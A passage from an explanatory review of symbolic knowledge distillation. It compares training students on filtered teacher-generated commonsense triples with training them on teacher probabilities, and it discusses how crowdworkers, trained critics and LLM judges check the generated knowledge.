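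| Duplicates removed, then filtered by the critic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

West and colleagues removed duplicates before applying the critic, so their filtered students trained on data like the even split in the bottom row. The formula for the critical teacher instead gives 0.625 and 0.375.

The filter also changes how much each event influences the student. An event that keeps 40 triples has 40 times as much influence as an event that keeps one, and the critic may reject every tail for some combinations of event and relation. The critic therefore partly determines which situations the student learns about. The formula allows this because it applies to whole statements.

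### Confidence lost, choice gained

The main loss is the teacher's degrees of confidence. Recording how often Curie generated each triple would have preserved some of this information and made the graph only slightly larger. A student could then give the frequent triples more weight during training.

It is less clear how well the lost probabilities indicated truth. West and colleagues tried using GPT-3's own probability for a statement to separate good triples from bad, but their trained critic did better at every level of strictness. A teacher can give a false statement a high probability because it is a common phrase, and logit matching would pass that high probability on to the student.

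In exchange, the researchers can choose what to pass on by writing the prompts and by filtering or deleting statements. Logit matching also allows some choice, since researchers select the texts or images the teacher processes, but this control is less precise. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, for instance, the student learned the shape of a 3 from the soft targets for other digits. Matching probabilities token by token also requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens, or some way of translating between their vocabularies. A student trained on written statements can use any vocabulary.

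When a teacher is more selective, its student covers less of the original range of text. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, measured this effect with three language models. They treated the largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, as the source of correct text. They trained a teacher with 360 million parameters on ten million of its samples, and then trained students with 135 million parameters on the teacher's samples. Lowering the teacher's temperature from 1 to 0.8 made its output more selective. The average log probability that the largest model gave to the student's texts rose from −4.52 to −0.79, so the student's output became much more typical, meaning more probable according to the largest model. But the average log probability that the student gave to the largest model's texts fell from −4.05 to −4.35, so the student covered less of the original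 range. The experiment did not test whether any of the texts were true.

### Other training on generated text

Like West and colleagues, Cha and Cho trained their students on samples from a teacher, but Cha and Cho's ten million texts are not a knowledge graph. Each text continues the word "The" for up to 512 tokens. The formula for the critical teacher also fits many methods unrelated to knowledge graphs, because *A* can stand for any filter that accepts or rejects a text. Symbolic knowledge distillation is therefore not a mathematically separate kind of training.

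Symbolic knowledge distillation stands out because its text consists of triples, each a claim that a person can judge without reading the others and delete without damaging them. A page of generated prose may contain a dozen claims, along with questions, jokes and transitions, and deleting one false sentence can make the next one meaningless. The collection of triples is also a resource in its own right.

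In *A Survey on Symbolic Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models*, Acharya, Velasquez and Song (2024) use the term more broadly. They contrast the soft outputs of traditional distillation with human-readable representations such as logical rules and decision trees, but they also include work on translation, summarisation and mathematical reasoning. In one approach they describe, a teacher generates summaries, and filters remove some of them, including those that misrepresent the original sentence. A smaller model trains on the rest and then generates summaries for the next round. In another approach, a scoring model trained on human preferences ranks a language model's outputs, and the language model trains on the best of them.

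A filtered summary is close to a checkable claim, since a reader can compare it with the original sentence and reject it if the two disagree. The translations that Kim and Rush generated are similar, because each pair amounts to a claim that two sentences mean the same thing, although they kept the pairs as training data without filtering them for accuracy. A preference ranking is less like a checkable claim, because people can prefer one answer to another without either being true or false. Mathematical solutions are harder to classify. A reader can check every line, but a line such as "so *x* = 4" depends on the lines before it, and removing a wrong line leaves those that depend on it without support.

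## Do sampled texts or teacher probabilities train the better student?

West and colleagues did not compare training on sampled text with training on teacher probabilities, because they had no access to GPT-3's full distribution, so their results do not show that text transfers knowledge better. Nobody else seems to have published this comparison for commonsense triples. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on web text, arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems.

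### How much one sample is worth

In the earlier example of the friend kept waiting, the teacher's probabilities give a student all three numbers at once (0.5 for "rude", 0.3 for "busy" and 0.2 for "punctual"), while a sampled tail gives it one word. With *n* samples, the share that are "rude" typically misses 0.5 by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

which is about 0.16 for ten samples and 0.05 for a hundred. Getting within 0.01 takes 2,500 samples.

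Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how this cost grows. In their setting a teacher assigns probabilities to |A| labels for each of |S| possible inputs, and the student sees *n* examples. These are the rates at which the student's error can shrink in the worst case:

| What the student sees for each example | Error shrinks in proportion to | Examples needed for an error of 0.1 with 1,000 inputs and 100 labels, ignoring constants |
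|---|---|---|
| One sampled label | √(\|S\|\|A\|/n) | 10,000,000 |
| One sampled label and its probability | \|S\|\|A\|/n | 1,000,000 |
| The probabilities of all labels | \|S\|/n | 10,000 |

A language model's labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, so |A| is in the tens of thousands. This term drops out of the formula only when the student receives the teacher's probability for every token.

West and colleagues could have tried the option in the middle row, because they had GPT-3's probabilities for the text it generated. But Zhao and Zhu found that adding such probabilities to the usual cross-entropy in the obvious way leaves the student biased no matter how many examples it trains on. They had to design a different loss to get the faster rate.

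Real students do better than the worst case because a neural network generalizes across similar inputs. What it learns about keeping a friend waiting also applies to keeping a colleague waiting, so samples for one prompt help with the other. Ten tails per event and relation would be a poor estimate of Curie's distribution for any single event, but West and colleagues had 165,000 events. Samples can make up for the missing probabilities if there are many samples, the prompts resemble each other, and the researchers keep duplicates, since these show which answers are common.

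### Random tokens and top tokens

Anshumann and colleagues measured how much of the teacher's distribution a student needs. They trained students on web text and varied the kind of target used at each position. The smaller student had 300 million parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The larger had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

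| Target at each position | Loss, smaller student (lower is better) | Loss, larger student | Average benchmark score, larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next token in the text, with no teacher | 2.81 | 2.37 | 55.6 |
| The teacher's 12 most probable tokens | 2.87 | 2.50 | 56.6 |
| About 12 tokens drawn at random from the teacher | 2.75 | 2.35 | 57.5 |
| All the teacher's probabilities | 2.75 | 2.34 | 57.5 |

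Training on randomly sampled tokens worked practically as well as training on the full distribution. Even with an average of 2.4 different tokens per position, sampling lowered the smaller student's loss to 2.77, about two-thirds of the possible improvement. Training on the 12 most probable tokens gave a higher loss than training without a teacher.

More text also narrowed the gap. When the smaller student trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, its loss was 2.48 with or without a teacher. Its average benchmark score was still higher with a teacher, 46.2 versus 45.0.

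People wrote the web text, however, so the students without a teacher were learning from samples of human writing. The experiment therefore changed the source of the tokens as well as whether students learned from single tokens or full distributions. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, came closer to a direct test. They distilled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters into one with 1 billion, mostly using full probabilities, and then repeated the distillation on an arithmetic puzzle with a single token drawn from the model's distribution at each position. When the teacher supplies that token, this is nearly the same as training on the teacher's text, except that they drew a new token instead of using the next one in the text.

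The students trained on single sampled tokens showed the same overall pattern as those trained on full probabilities. This suggests that sampling did no great harm, but the comparison was a check on the study's other conclusions and did not measure how much sampling hurt the students.

A newer result seems to contradict the finding that top tokens make poor targets. In *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, Ghita and Desai (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 1.7-billion-parameter one, using long written-out solutions as the text. Students given only the teacher's 15 most probable tokens scored 0.477 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 0.474 for students given all 151,936.

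Several differences help to explain this. At 93% of positions, those 15 tokens held at least 99% of the teacher's probability, so leaving out the rest lost little. Ghita and Desai's loss compared only the relative probabilities of the selected tokens, so it did not push every other token towards zero. Their students were already trained models, and in the test they always chose the most probable token, which hides errors in the probabilities of less likely tokens. The students' disagreement with the teacher's full distribution did grow. All the distilled students scored below the model they started from, so the experiment shows that truncation did no extra damage to their scores, but not that distillation helped.

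The same cut-off did not work for every model either. With NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano models, 131 tokens were enough, but students trained on 13 or 26 tokens never produced the marker that ends the reasoning, so Ghita and Desai could not score them.

For commonsense, random samples look like the safer choice. An event has many reasonable consequences, so the teacher's probability is likely to be more spread out than in the middle of a worked solution. A graph also needs several tails for each event, not just the most probable one.

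### When the teacher scores the student's own text

Training on a teacher's text exposes a student to few of its own mistakes. If the student makes an early error when generating text, it has to continue from a position its training never covered, and the errors can accumulate. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposes addressing this by having the student write the training text. The teacher computes its probabilities at every position, and the student trains to match them. Off-policy distillation instead uses text from the teacher or another fixed source.

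The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct answers. The Qwen team applied each method to a student with 8 billion parameters that they had first trained on text from larger models.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter student | AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | AIME 2025 | GPU hours for the added stage |
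|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Teacher's text, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Teacher's text, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

The last row does not establish that probabilities train a better student than text, because the on-policy stage came on top of the text stage and the report does not include a student that spent another 1,800 GPU hours on teacher-written text. The on-policy stage also changed two things at once, since the student trained on probabilities instead of single tokens and on its own writing instead of the teacher's.

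Training a student on its own writing can help a great deal, even without the teacher's probabilities. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student with 4 billion parameters gained 30.2 percentage points across four mathematics contests from a method that used teacher texts to write criteria for marking the student's own attempts, compared with 1.7 points from fine-tuning on stored teacher texts.

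Piskorz and colleagues separated the factors more carefully by changing whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text while keeping the rest of the training the same. The best average accuracy on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems was 72% for students trained on their own text and 73% for those trained on the teacher's. The measure of mismatch between student and teacher mattered more. Students scored between 71% and 73% when the loss weighted each token by the teacher's probability, as in ordinary distillation, but between 35% and 72% when it used the student's probability.

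On-policy training did have a 10 to 15% advantage on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzle. It also did better on mathematics problems with longer solutions, although Piskorz and colleagues ran each of those conditions only once. Other work is also divided. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that on-policy training can often beat off-policy training with much less data. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that training on a stored collection of the student's texts often works better than training on fresh ones.

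It is uncertain how much of this applies to triples. On-policy training would probably help less with them than with solutions hundreds of tokens long, because the tails in ATOMIC10x average about five words, which leaves little room for one error to lead to another.

### What each method requires

| | Training on teacher-written text | Matching stored probabilities | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
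| Access to the teacher | its text | its probabilities for a fixed text | its probabilities for whatever the student writes |
| Vocabulary | any | shared or aligned | shared or aligned |
| When the teacher runs | once, before training | once, before training | throughout training |
| What researchers store | text | several numbers for every token | little, if the teacher runs alongside the student |

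The choice between sampled texts and teacher probabilities usually depends on researchers' access to the teacher. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the strongest teachers for web agents, programs that operate websites, usually don't provide their full probability distributions or share a vocabulary with the student. With an open-weight teacher, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can train on both texts and probabilities. *DistilQwen2.5* (2025) trained its students first on text and then on the teacher's logits, with an extra step to align tokens when the vocabularies differed.

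Ghita and Desai stored the teacher's probabilities for 15 tokens at each of about 906 million positions in their text, which took up 116 gigabytes. The full distributions would have needed about 275 terabytes at two bytes per number. Storing the teacher's output also cut the time for each training step by 38%, because the teacher no longer had to run alongside the student.

On-policy distillation cannot save the teacher's output in advance, because the student's text keeps changing. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* cites the extra computation as one reason to avoid it. A version that needs less computation uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek rejected this shortcut for its V4 models because the estimates can be noisy and make training unstable, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy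 Distillation* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company instead saves the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the full logits from it when needed.

In the 2021 study, the only obstacle to training the student on the teacher's probabilities was lack of access to them. GPT-3 and the GPT-2 student share a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so matching their tokens would not have been a problem. Curie's full probabilities for 6.46 million tails of about five words each would have filled three or four terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. A research group could now run the missing comparison with an open-weight teacher by training one student on the generated tails and another on the teacher's probabilities at the same positions.

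West and colleagues had OpenAI's permission to release GPT-3's generations. Besides having technical access to a model, a research group that wants to repeat their work needs to check that the provider's terms, or the licence of an open-weight model, allow it to train a student on the output and to publish the output as a resource.

### Keeping unwanted output from the student

A teacher's text contains its style as well as its knowledge. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* describes that style as a burden on small students, which have to learn an unfamiliar way of writing along with the useful decisions. Probabilities can carry style too. When Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish, nearly all their students switched to Spanish, including those that matched the teacher's full distribution. The exceptions were students that trained on their own text with a loss weighted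 by their own probabilities. Symbolic knowledge distillation avoids much of this problem because a tail such as "rude" carries little style.

Text is also easier to filter than probabilities. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images. Researchers can train a student on only the teacher's written solutions that reach the correct answer, while on-policy distillation passes on everything the teacher does.

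Filtering the sampled texts does not change the teacher's probabilities. If a critic rejects the false tail "punctual", a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities at the same position is still trained to give that word a probability of 0.2.

With one-word tails, researchers could set that target to zero and rescale the others. But longer tails, good and bad, often begin with the same token, such as "to", and the teacher's probability for "to" covers them all. The critic judges only complete statements, so to remove the bad tails' share of that probability, researchers would have to work out how likely the teacher is to finish the tail badly after "to".

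## How is the generated knowledge checked?

In ordinary distillation, researchers check the student after training by measuring its loss on new text, how closely its probabilities agree with the teacher's, or its score on a task, such as the 74 errors that Hinton and colleagues' small network made on handwritten digits. Each measure is a total over many examples, so researchers can see from a poor result that something went wrong, but not which of the teacher's probabilities to correct. They can also test the teacher's overall accuracy before training, but they can't mark a single probability, such as 0.175 for "garbage truck" in one picture, as true or false.

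A person can judge a triple before any student model trains on it. West and colleagues used these judgements to estimate the graph's quality and to train the critic.

### The ratings

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each triple written as a rough sentence, such as "PersonX makes her own clothes, as a result, PersonX feels, artistic". They chose one of five answers.

| Answer | Meaning in the instructions | Counts as |
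|---|---|---|
| always/often | always or quite often true | accepted |
| sometimes/likely | sometimes true, true for some people, or likely | accepted |
| farfetched/never | false, or unlikely at best | rejected |
| invalid | makes no sense | rejected |
| too unfamiliar to judge | the worker does not know one of the phrases | no judgement |

Three workers rated each of 3,000 triples from ATOMIC10x, and a majority vote decided whether it was accepted, unless one of them found the triple too unfamiliar to judge. They accepted 78.5% of the triples, rejected 18.7% and gave no judgement on 2.8%.

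West and colleagues measured how far the workers agreed with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share that would agree if the workers answered at random in the same overall proportions. Kappa was 40.8, usually described as moderate, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Suppose workers accept 80% of triples. Two workers answering at random would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. A kappa of 40.8 would then mean that the actual workers agreed about 81% of the time.

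West and colleagues also report an "accuracy agreement" of 90.5% but do not define the term. The figure is what one would expect if it measures how often a single worker sided with the majority of three. If so, one worker disagreed with the other two on more than a quarter of the triples. Some of this disagreement is probably due to carelessness, but people can also reasonably differ on, for example, whether someone who keeps a friend waiting comes across as busy.

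### The critic and its price

For the critic, West and colleagues chose 10,000 triples at random and had only one worker rate each. If a single worker disagrees with the majority about one time in ten, roughly 1,000 of these labels would have been different with three workers. The researchers used 8,000 triples for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for a final test.

The critic is RoBERTa-Large, a language model used mostly to classify text. The best version was first trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. That task resembles judging whether a tail follows from an event, which may be why the training helped.

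In the formula for the critical teacher, the critic outputs 1 if a triple's score reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. West and colleagues tried several cut-offs and used human ratings to measure the quality of the triples that remained. The last three columns below are approximate values derived from their figures.

| Triples kept | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptable triples lost in this step | Rejected triples removed in this step | Acceptable triples lost for each one removed |
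|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | 78.5% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 9.5% | 590,000 | 730,000 | 0.8 |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 6.8% | 480,000 | 190,000 | 2.6 |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 3.8% | 1,170,000 | 190,000 | 6 |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.7% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 10 |

The first filtering step removes more bad triples than good ones. After that, the number of good triples lost for each bad one removed rises steeply. Altogether, the strictest filter discards about 2.7 million acceptable triples, more than half of those in the graph, to remove about 1.15 million rejected ones.

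Discarding this many triples is affordable only because a machine wrote them. At about 0.1 cents each, the discarded triples cost roughly 2,500 dollars to generate. Paying people 6 cents each to write them would have cost about 160,000 dollars.

West and colleagues also tested whether a strict filter keeps only bland, repetitive statements. They removed tails until no two for the same event and relation had very similar wording. About 68% of the unfiltered graph remained, compared with 80% of the most strictly filtered one, so the filtered graph's wording was less repetitive. They suggest that GPT-3 may reuse the same sentence patterns when it produces nonsense, but they did not investigate further. The test would miss tails that express the same idea in different words.

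### What the critic detects

West and colleagues describe two kinds of triple that the critic removes. In one, the event and the tail make sense separately but not together, as when X cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. In the other, one of the phrases is odd on its own, as in "PersonX has a fire in the bath".

To see how much each kind matters, *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* compared the full critic with restricted versions using average precision, which is higher when a critic ranks acceptable triples above the others. A random order scored 79.3. A critic that saw only the tail scored 81.9, and one that saw only the event scored 86.2. A version that added separate scores for the event and the tail, without considering how the two fit together, scored 87.1. The full critic scored 94.0.

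Slightly more than half of the critic's advantage over a random order, 7.8 of 14.7 points, comes from faults it can detect in a single phrase. Most of those 7.8 points come from faults in the event. Each event appears in about 39 triples on average, so one bad event from Davinci can spoil dozens of them. Filtering the 165,000 events before Curie generated any tails might have improved the graph with little extra work, though West and colleagues do not report trying it. The remaining 6.9 points depend on whether the inference follows from the event, and judging that requires commonsense.

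West and colleagues tried using GPT-3's own probabilities as a filter. They tested both the total log probability of the text and the average per token, which avoids penalizing statements for their length. Neither performed nearly as well as the critic. One likely reason is that a tail can be improbable because it is unusual rather than false, such as being punished for stealing a grandfather's sword.

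### Weaker teachers with a critic

A good enough filter might make the choice of teacher less important. West and colleagues tested this with two open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and T5-11B (11 billion). They had workers rate 2,000 triples from each model, with one worker per triple, and trained a separate critic for each model and another for the human-written ATOMIC 2020. The table gives the share of triples that workers judged valid in test sets of 300.

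| Source of the triples | All 300 | Best 50% (150) | Best 30% (90) | Best 10% (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (ATOMIC 2020) | 84.0% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 79.3% | 90.7% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-J | 71.7% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| T5-11B | 64.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

Before filtering, the sources differ in accuracy by almost 20 points, but among the best 30% of triples they are all close to 90%. A research group could therefore use a cheaper teacher, generate more triples and discard more of them.

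West and colleagues also note that GPT-3 approaches 100% under extreme filtering, while the other sources level off at about 90%. This is weak evidence that GPT-3 is a better teacher, because in the last column all 30 of its triples were valid, compared with 27 or 28 out of 30 for the others. Even the unfiltered figures are uncertain. In a separate sample of 1,000 triples, each rated by three workers, T5-11B reached 71.7%, seven points higher than in this table.

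### What "accepted" means

Workers were instructed to accept a triple that is true for some people, so the 96.4% acceptance rate doesn't measure how many triples are usually true. Two opposite tails can both pass, such as feeling relieved and feeling frightened after quitting a job. The critic trained only on whether workers accepted a triple, so it did not learn to distinguish usual outcomes from occasional ones. The acceptance label is therefore of little use to an application that needs the most likely consequence of an event.

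The critic and the final evaluation also depend on the same kind of rating. West and colleagues used the same questions and marketplace for both, and the same requirement that workers had done well on earlier tasks of this kind. If those workers tend to accept a common stereotype, the critic learns to accept it, and the workers rate it as correct in the evaluation. The evaluation shows convincingly that the critic can predict what such workers will accept, but it cannot reveal mistakes that the workers share.

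In *GOLD*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to clean ATOMIC10x without human ratings. Their program looks for triples that conflict with frequent patterns in the graph or fit badly with neighbouring triples. It learns by comparing the graph's triples with versions in which a random phrase replaces the head or the tail. To find out whether the cleaning helped, they trained question-answering models on questions made from the graph and tested the models on five commonsense benchmarks.

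Average accuracy rose only from 69.3% to 70.3%. It improved on two benchmarks, including one about physical objects (from 73.8% to 79.0%), and fell on the other three, including one about social situations, the main subject of ATOMIC10x. Cleaning the graph with an older method lowered the average to 68.0%. These results show that a cleaner graph need not make a model much better at a task. They do not show that West and colleagues' critic was useless, because the filters tested here were different.

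### Language models as judges

A large language model could replace the human raters or the critic, but this worked badly in a 2023 test. Deng and colleagues took 1,000 triples from a version of ConceptNet with artificial errors added and had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT rank them by comparing two at a time. GPT-3.5 placed only 27% of the errors at the suspicious end of the ranking and ChatGPT only 26%, compared with 87% for the researchers' own program.

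Later models did better. In a small test in *ThinkEval* (2025), GPT-4o correctly kept 71 triples, wrongly kept 10 and wrongly rejected 12. Its precision (the share of kept triples that are correct) was therefore 88%, and its recall (the share of correct triples that are kept) was 86%. *ThinkEval* estimates that using the model for intermediate filtering and people only for the final check saves 70 to 75% of the human work.

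A model can also filter its own output. In *Noise or Nuance*, Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2025) had Qwen3 8B complete factual triples, such as those stating which countries share a land border. They then prompted the same model three times to score each triple's quality from 0 to 100, and kept the triples that averaged at least 50. Precision rose from 0.101 to 0.438, while recall fell only slightly, from 0.310 to 0.305.

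This looks much better than the filter based on GPT-3's probabilities, but part of the gain came from removing bad answers that an earlier step had added. In that step, Clay and colleagues had used the language model to help extract answers from its own longer responses, which produced many bad ones. Extracting the answers with fixed text patterns alone gave a precision of 0.268 without any judge. The test also covered only 100 cases.

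Other work uses separate models for generation, filtering and evaluation. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2026), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models*, generated commonsense sentences with Qwen2.5-72B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each sentence from 1 to 10 for grammar and plausibility, and they discarded anything below 4. After training student models on the rest, they used GPT-4o to compare the student models' writing with human writing. GPT-4o agreed with human evaluators 81.6% of the time.

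These experiments showed a trade-off between quality and diversity. When Zhang and colleagues selected sentences only by their quality score, the student was rated 46.1 for quality and 30.8 for diversity. When they selected for both, the ratings were 44.7 and 34.2. West and colleagues found that filtering made their graph more diverse, so a quality filter can evidently either increase or reduce diversity.

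Keeping the generator and the judge separate is meant to prevent self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own output. *Selective Reception* (2026), which builds graphs of ideas from medieval Jewish commentaries, uses a judge from a different company for the same reason. It also lists biases towards longer answers and answers in a particular position, and compares the judge's verdicts with experts'.

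*GRID* (2026) reports that three human reviewers agreed with 80.6% of a language model's 191 verdicts on whether an extracted triple was correct. The reviewers saw each verdict before marking whether they agreed, which may have made them more likely to agree. It would have been a harder test if they had judged the triples before seeing the verdicts.

Several judges can still make the same mistakes. In *BLADE* (2026), three language models judged factual triples from supplied evidence, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.690, or 69.0 on the scale used above. This is well above the 40.8 for West and colleagues' workers, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. High agreement could mean that the models are right, or that they find the same false statements plausible. *BLADE* acknowledges that such a panel is not an independent source of truth, so it accepts a verdict only if all three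 models agree, each is at least 80% confident and each cites the evidence.

### Checking against a source

Encyclopaedic facts can often be checked against evidence on the web, so a judge doesn't have to rely on plausibility alone. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, generated 38.4 million triples about people, places and other entities, mostly with GPT-5.1. The triples come without references, so the checkers had to search for evidence. People rated 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples as true, and a language model with web search rated 92.8% of a sample of 1,000 as true.

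In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) instead kept a source passage for every triple. They wanted a reliable medical graph about diabetes more than a student model. They trained GraphMERT, an 80-million-parameter model, on 350,000 medical abstracts and 28,533 triples from UMLS, an expert-made medical vocabulary. Given a passage, a head and a relation, GraphMERT predicts likely words for the tail, and a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, joins some of them into a phrase.

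Two automatic filters follow. The first removes tails containing words that GraphMERT did not predict. The second compares numerical representations of the meanings of the triple and its passage, and removes the triple if they are not similar enough. This filter alone cut about 1.54 million candidates to 138,201.

Belova and colleagues then used language models to judge the resulting graph in two ways. For the support score, the model is given a triple with its passage and checks whether the passage supports the triple and whether the triple makes logical sense. For the validity score, the model is given only the triple and checks whether it is valid, for example whether it uses its relation properly. They compared GraphMERT's graph with graphs made by prompting larger models to extract triples from the same abstracts.

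| Graph | Support, judged by Qwen3-32B | Support, judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Validity, judged by Qwen3-32B | Validity, judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | 69.8% | 79.7% | 68.7% | 81.3% |
| Prompted Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 66.0% |
| Prompted Grok 4 Fast | 79.4% | 73.3% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Expert-made UMLS triples | – | – | 53.4% | 82.5% |

GraphMERT beats the prompted Qwen model in every column, even when Qwen judges its own triples. The Qwen graph's errors include "(diabetes, has_finding_site, urban area)", where the relation should lead to a body part. Another triple links diabetes to mammography as a method, apparently because one abstract mentions both.

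However, the scores depend heavily on the judge, so a single percentage from one judge is weak evidence of how many triples are correct. Qwen rated only 53.4% of the expert-made triples valid, while Gemini rated 82.5% valid. Qwen's low score is more likely due to frequent misinterpretation of the relations in the experts' vocabulary than to many errors in the vocabulary itself. The ranking of the graphs can also change: Grok's graph has the best support score when Qwen is the judge, but GraphMERT's has the best when Gemini is.

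A judge can also accept triples because they are vague. Belova and colleagues noticed that a smaller Qwen model often produced tails such as "disease" or "complication", which are easy to accept for almost any medical passage. Human ratings of commonsense could have the same weakness, since workers have little reason to reject a tail that is true but uninformative.

When Qwen rescored the graphs without the triples it had labelled invalid, GraphMERT's support score rose from 69.8% to 76.9%, and the prompted Qwen graph's rose from 40.2% to 55.6%. As with West and colleagues' critic, the filter and the final score come from the same source, so some of this improvement may only reflect consistency between Qwen's two sets of judgments.

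A source passage helps people as well as models check a triple, because anyone who doubts it can go back to the abstract. This can show only that the abstract supports the triple, and the abstract may itself be wrong. Checking against a source is also of little use for ATOMIC10x, because GPT-3 generated those triples without a source passage and writers rarely state the everyday inferences that would confirm them.

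Researchers can also check triples by using them to answer questions. Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a model to extract triples from documents and then look up those triples to answer questions. They rewarded correct answers and used that reward to train both the extraction and the answering. For a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on four question sets from 36.8% to 46.6%. They acknowledge that the reward directly tests only the triples that the model looks up while answering the training questions. A false triple that isn't needed for any of those questions can stay in the collection without lowering the score.

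## Did the machine-written graph beat the human one, and the student its teacher?

West and colleagues claim that their machine-written graph surpasses the human-written ATOMIC 2020 in quantity, quality and diversity, and that COMET-distil has better commonsense than its teacher, GPT-3, despite being 100 times smaller. COMET-distil did beat the GPT-3 model it was tested against, but that model was probably not the one 100 times its size. The machine-written graph is larger, but whether it leads in quality and diversity depends on what one compares.

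### The students' results

West and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 inputs from the held-out part of ATOMIC 2020, each an event with a relation. The models wrote the tails, and crowdworkers rated them on the same scale used for the graph. Every model except GPT-3 is a version of GPT-2 XL.

| Model | Triples accepted in its training graph | Tails accepted in the test | Tails rejected in the test |
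|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL without training on triples | – | 45.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt | – | 73.3% | 24.1% |
| COMET, trained on ATOMIC 2020 | 86.8% | 81.5% | 16.3% |
| COMET-distil, all 6.5 million triples | 78.5% | 78.4% | 19.2% |
| COMET-distil, best 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% | 14.9% |
| COMET-distil, best 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% | 10.2% |

With 1,000 inputs, a gap of less than about three and a half points between two models could easily be chance. The unfiltered student's 5.1-point lead over GPT-3 and the strictly filtered student's 6-point lead over the human-trained COMET are both larger than that. The gaps in the other two comparisons with the human-trained COMET are too small to show which model is better.

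The test events came from ATOMIC 2020. This favoured the human-trained COMET, which had trained on events from the same source. On the other hand, the critic that selected COMET-distil's training data had learned from the same kind of ratings used to score the test.

West and colleagues call the strictly filtered COMET-distil the best available model for supplying a single good tail on demand. But they compared it only with a COMET built on GPT-2 XL, which is a sound way to compare the two graphs but doesn't show which model is best. In an earlier test by Hwang and colleagues, a COMET built on BART scored 12 points higher than the GPT-2 XL version. That test covered more relations, so its percentages don't apply here, but a BART model trained on human triples might have matched COMET-distil.

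### Which GPT-3 did the student beat?

COMET-distil is about 100 times smaller than Davinci, but the GPT-3 model that scored 73.3% was almost certainly Curie. West and colleagues never say outright which model it was, but they state that the method was the same as for the graph, where Davinci generated the events and Curie wrote the tails. The test supplied the events, so GPT-3 had to write only the tails.

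A comparison with Hwang and colleagues' results also suggests that this test used a smaller GPT-3. In their test, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored half a point more than the GPT-2 XL version of COMET, but in this one GPT-3 scored 8.2 points less. A smaller model would explain much of the change, though the prompts and relations were different too.

If EleutherAI's estimate of Curie's size is right, the student beat a model less than five times as large as itself. Davinci would probably have been harder to beat. In EleutherAI's measurements, it scored 9.6 points more than Curie on HellaSwag, 4.6 more on WinoGrande (a test of working out who or what a pronoun refers to) and 2.5 more on PIQA (a test of physical commonsense). Gains of that size could have eliminated the unfiltered student's 5.1-point lead. The strictly filtered student led by 14.2 points, so it might have beaten Davinci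 too, but West and colleagues do not report that test.

### Why a student can pass its teacher

Students in ordinary distillation usually do somewhat worse than their teachers, so the unfiltered student's result surprised West and colleagues. They suggest that converting GPT-3's knowledge to text and training GPT-2 XL on it may have removed some of GPT-3's mistakes. The student may also benefit, they suggest, from specialising in commonsense, while GPT-3 is a general-purpose model. They left both ideas for others to test.

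Raters accepted 78.5% of GPT-3's triples in the graph but only 73.3% of its tails in the test. West and colleagues attribute the difference to different raters and to the change from machine-written to human-written events. The unfiltered student scored 78.4% on the human-written events, so it roughly matched the quality of its training data without exceeding it, even though GPT-3 did worse on those events.

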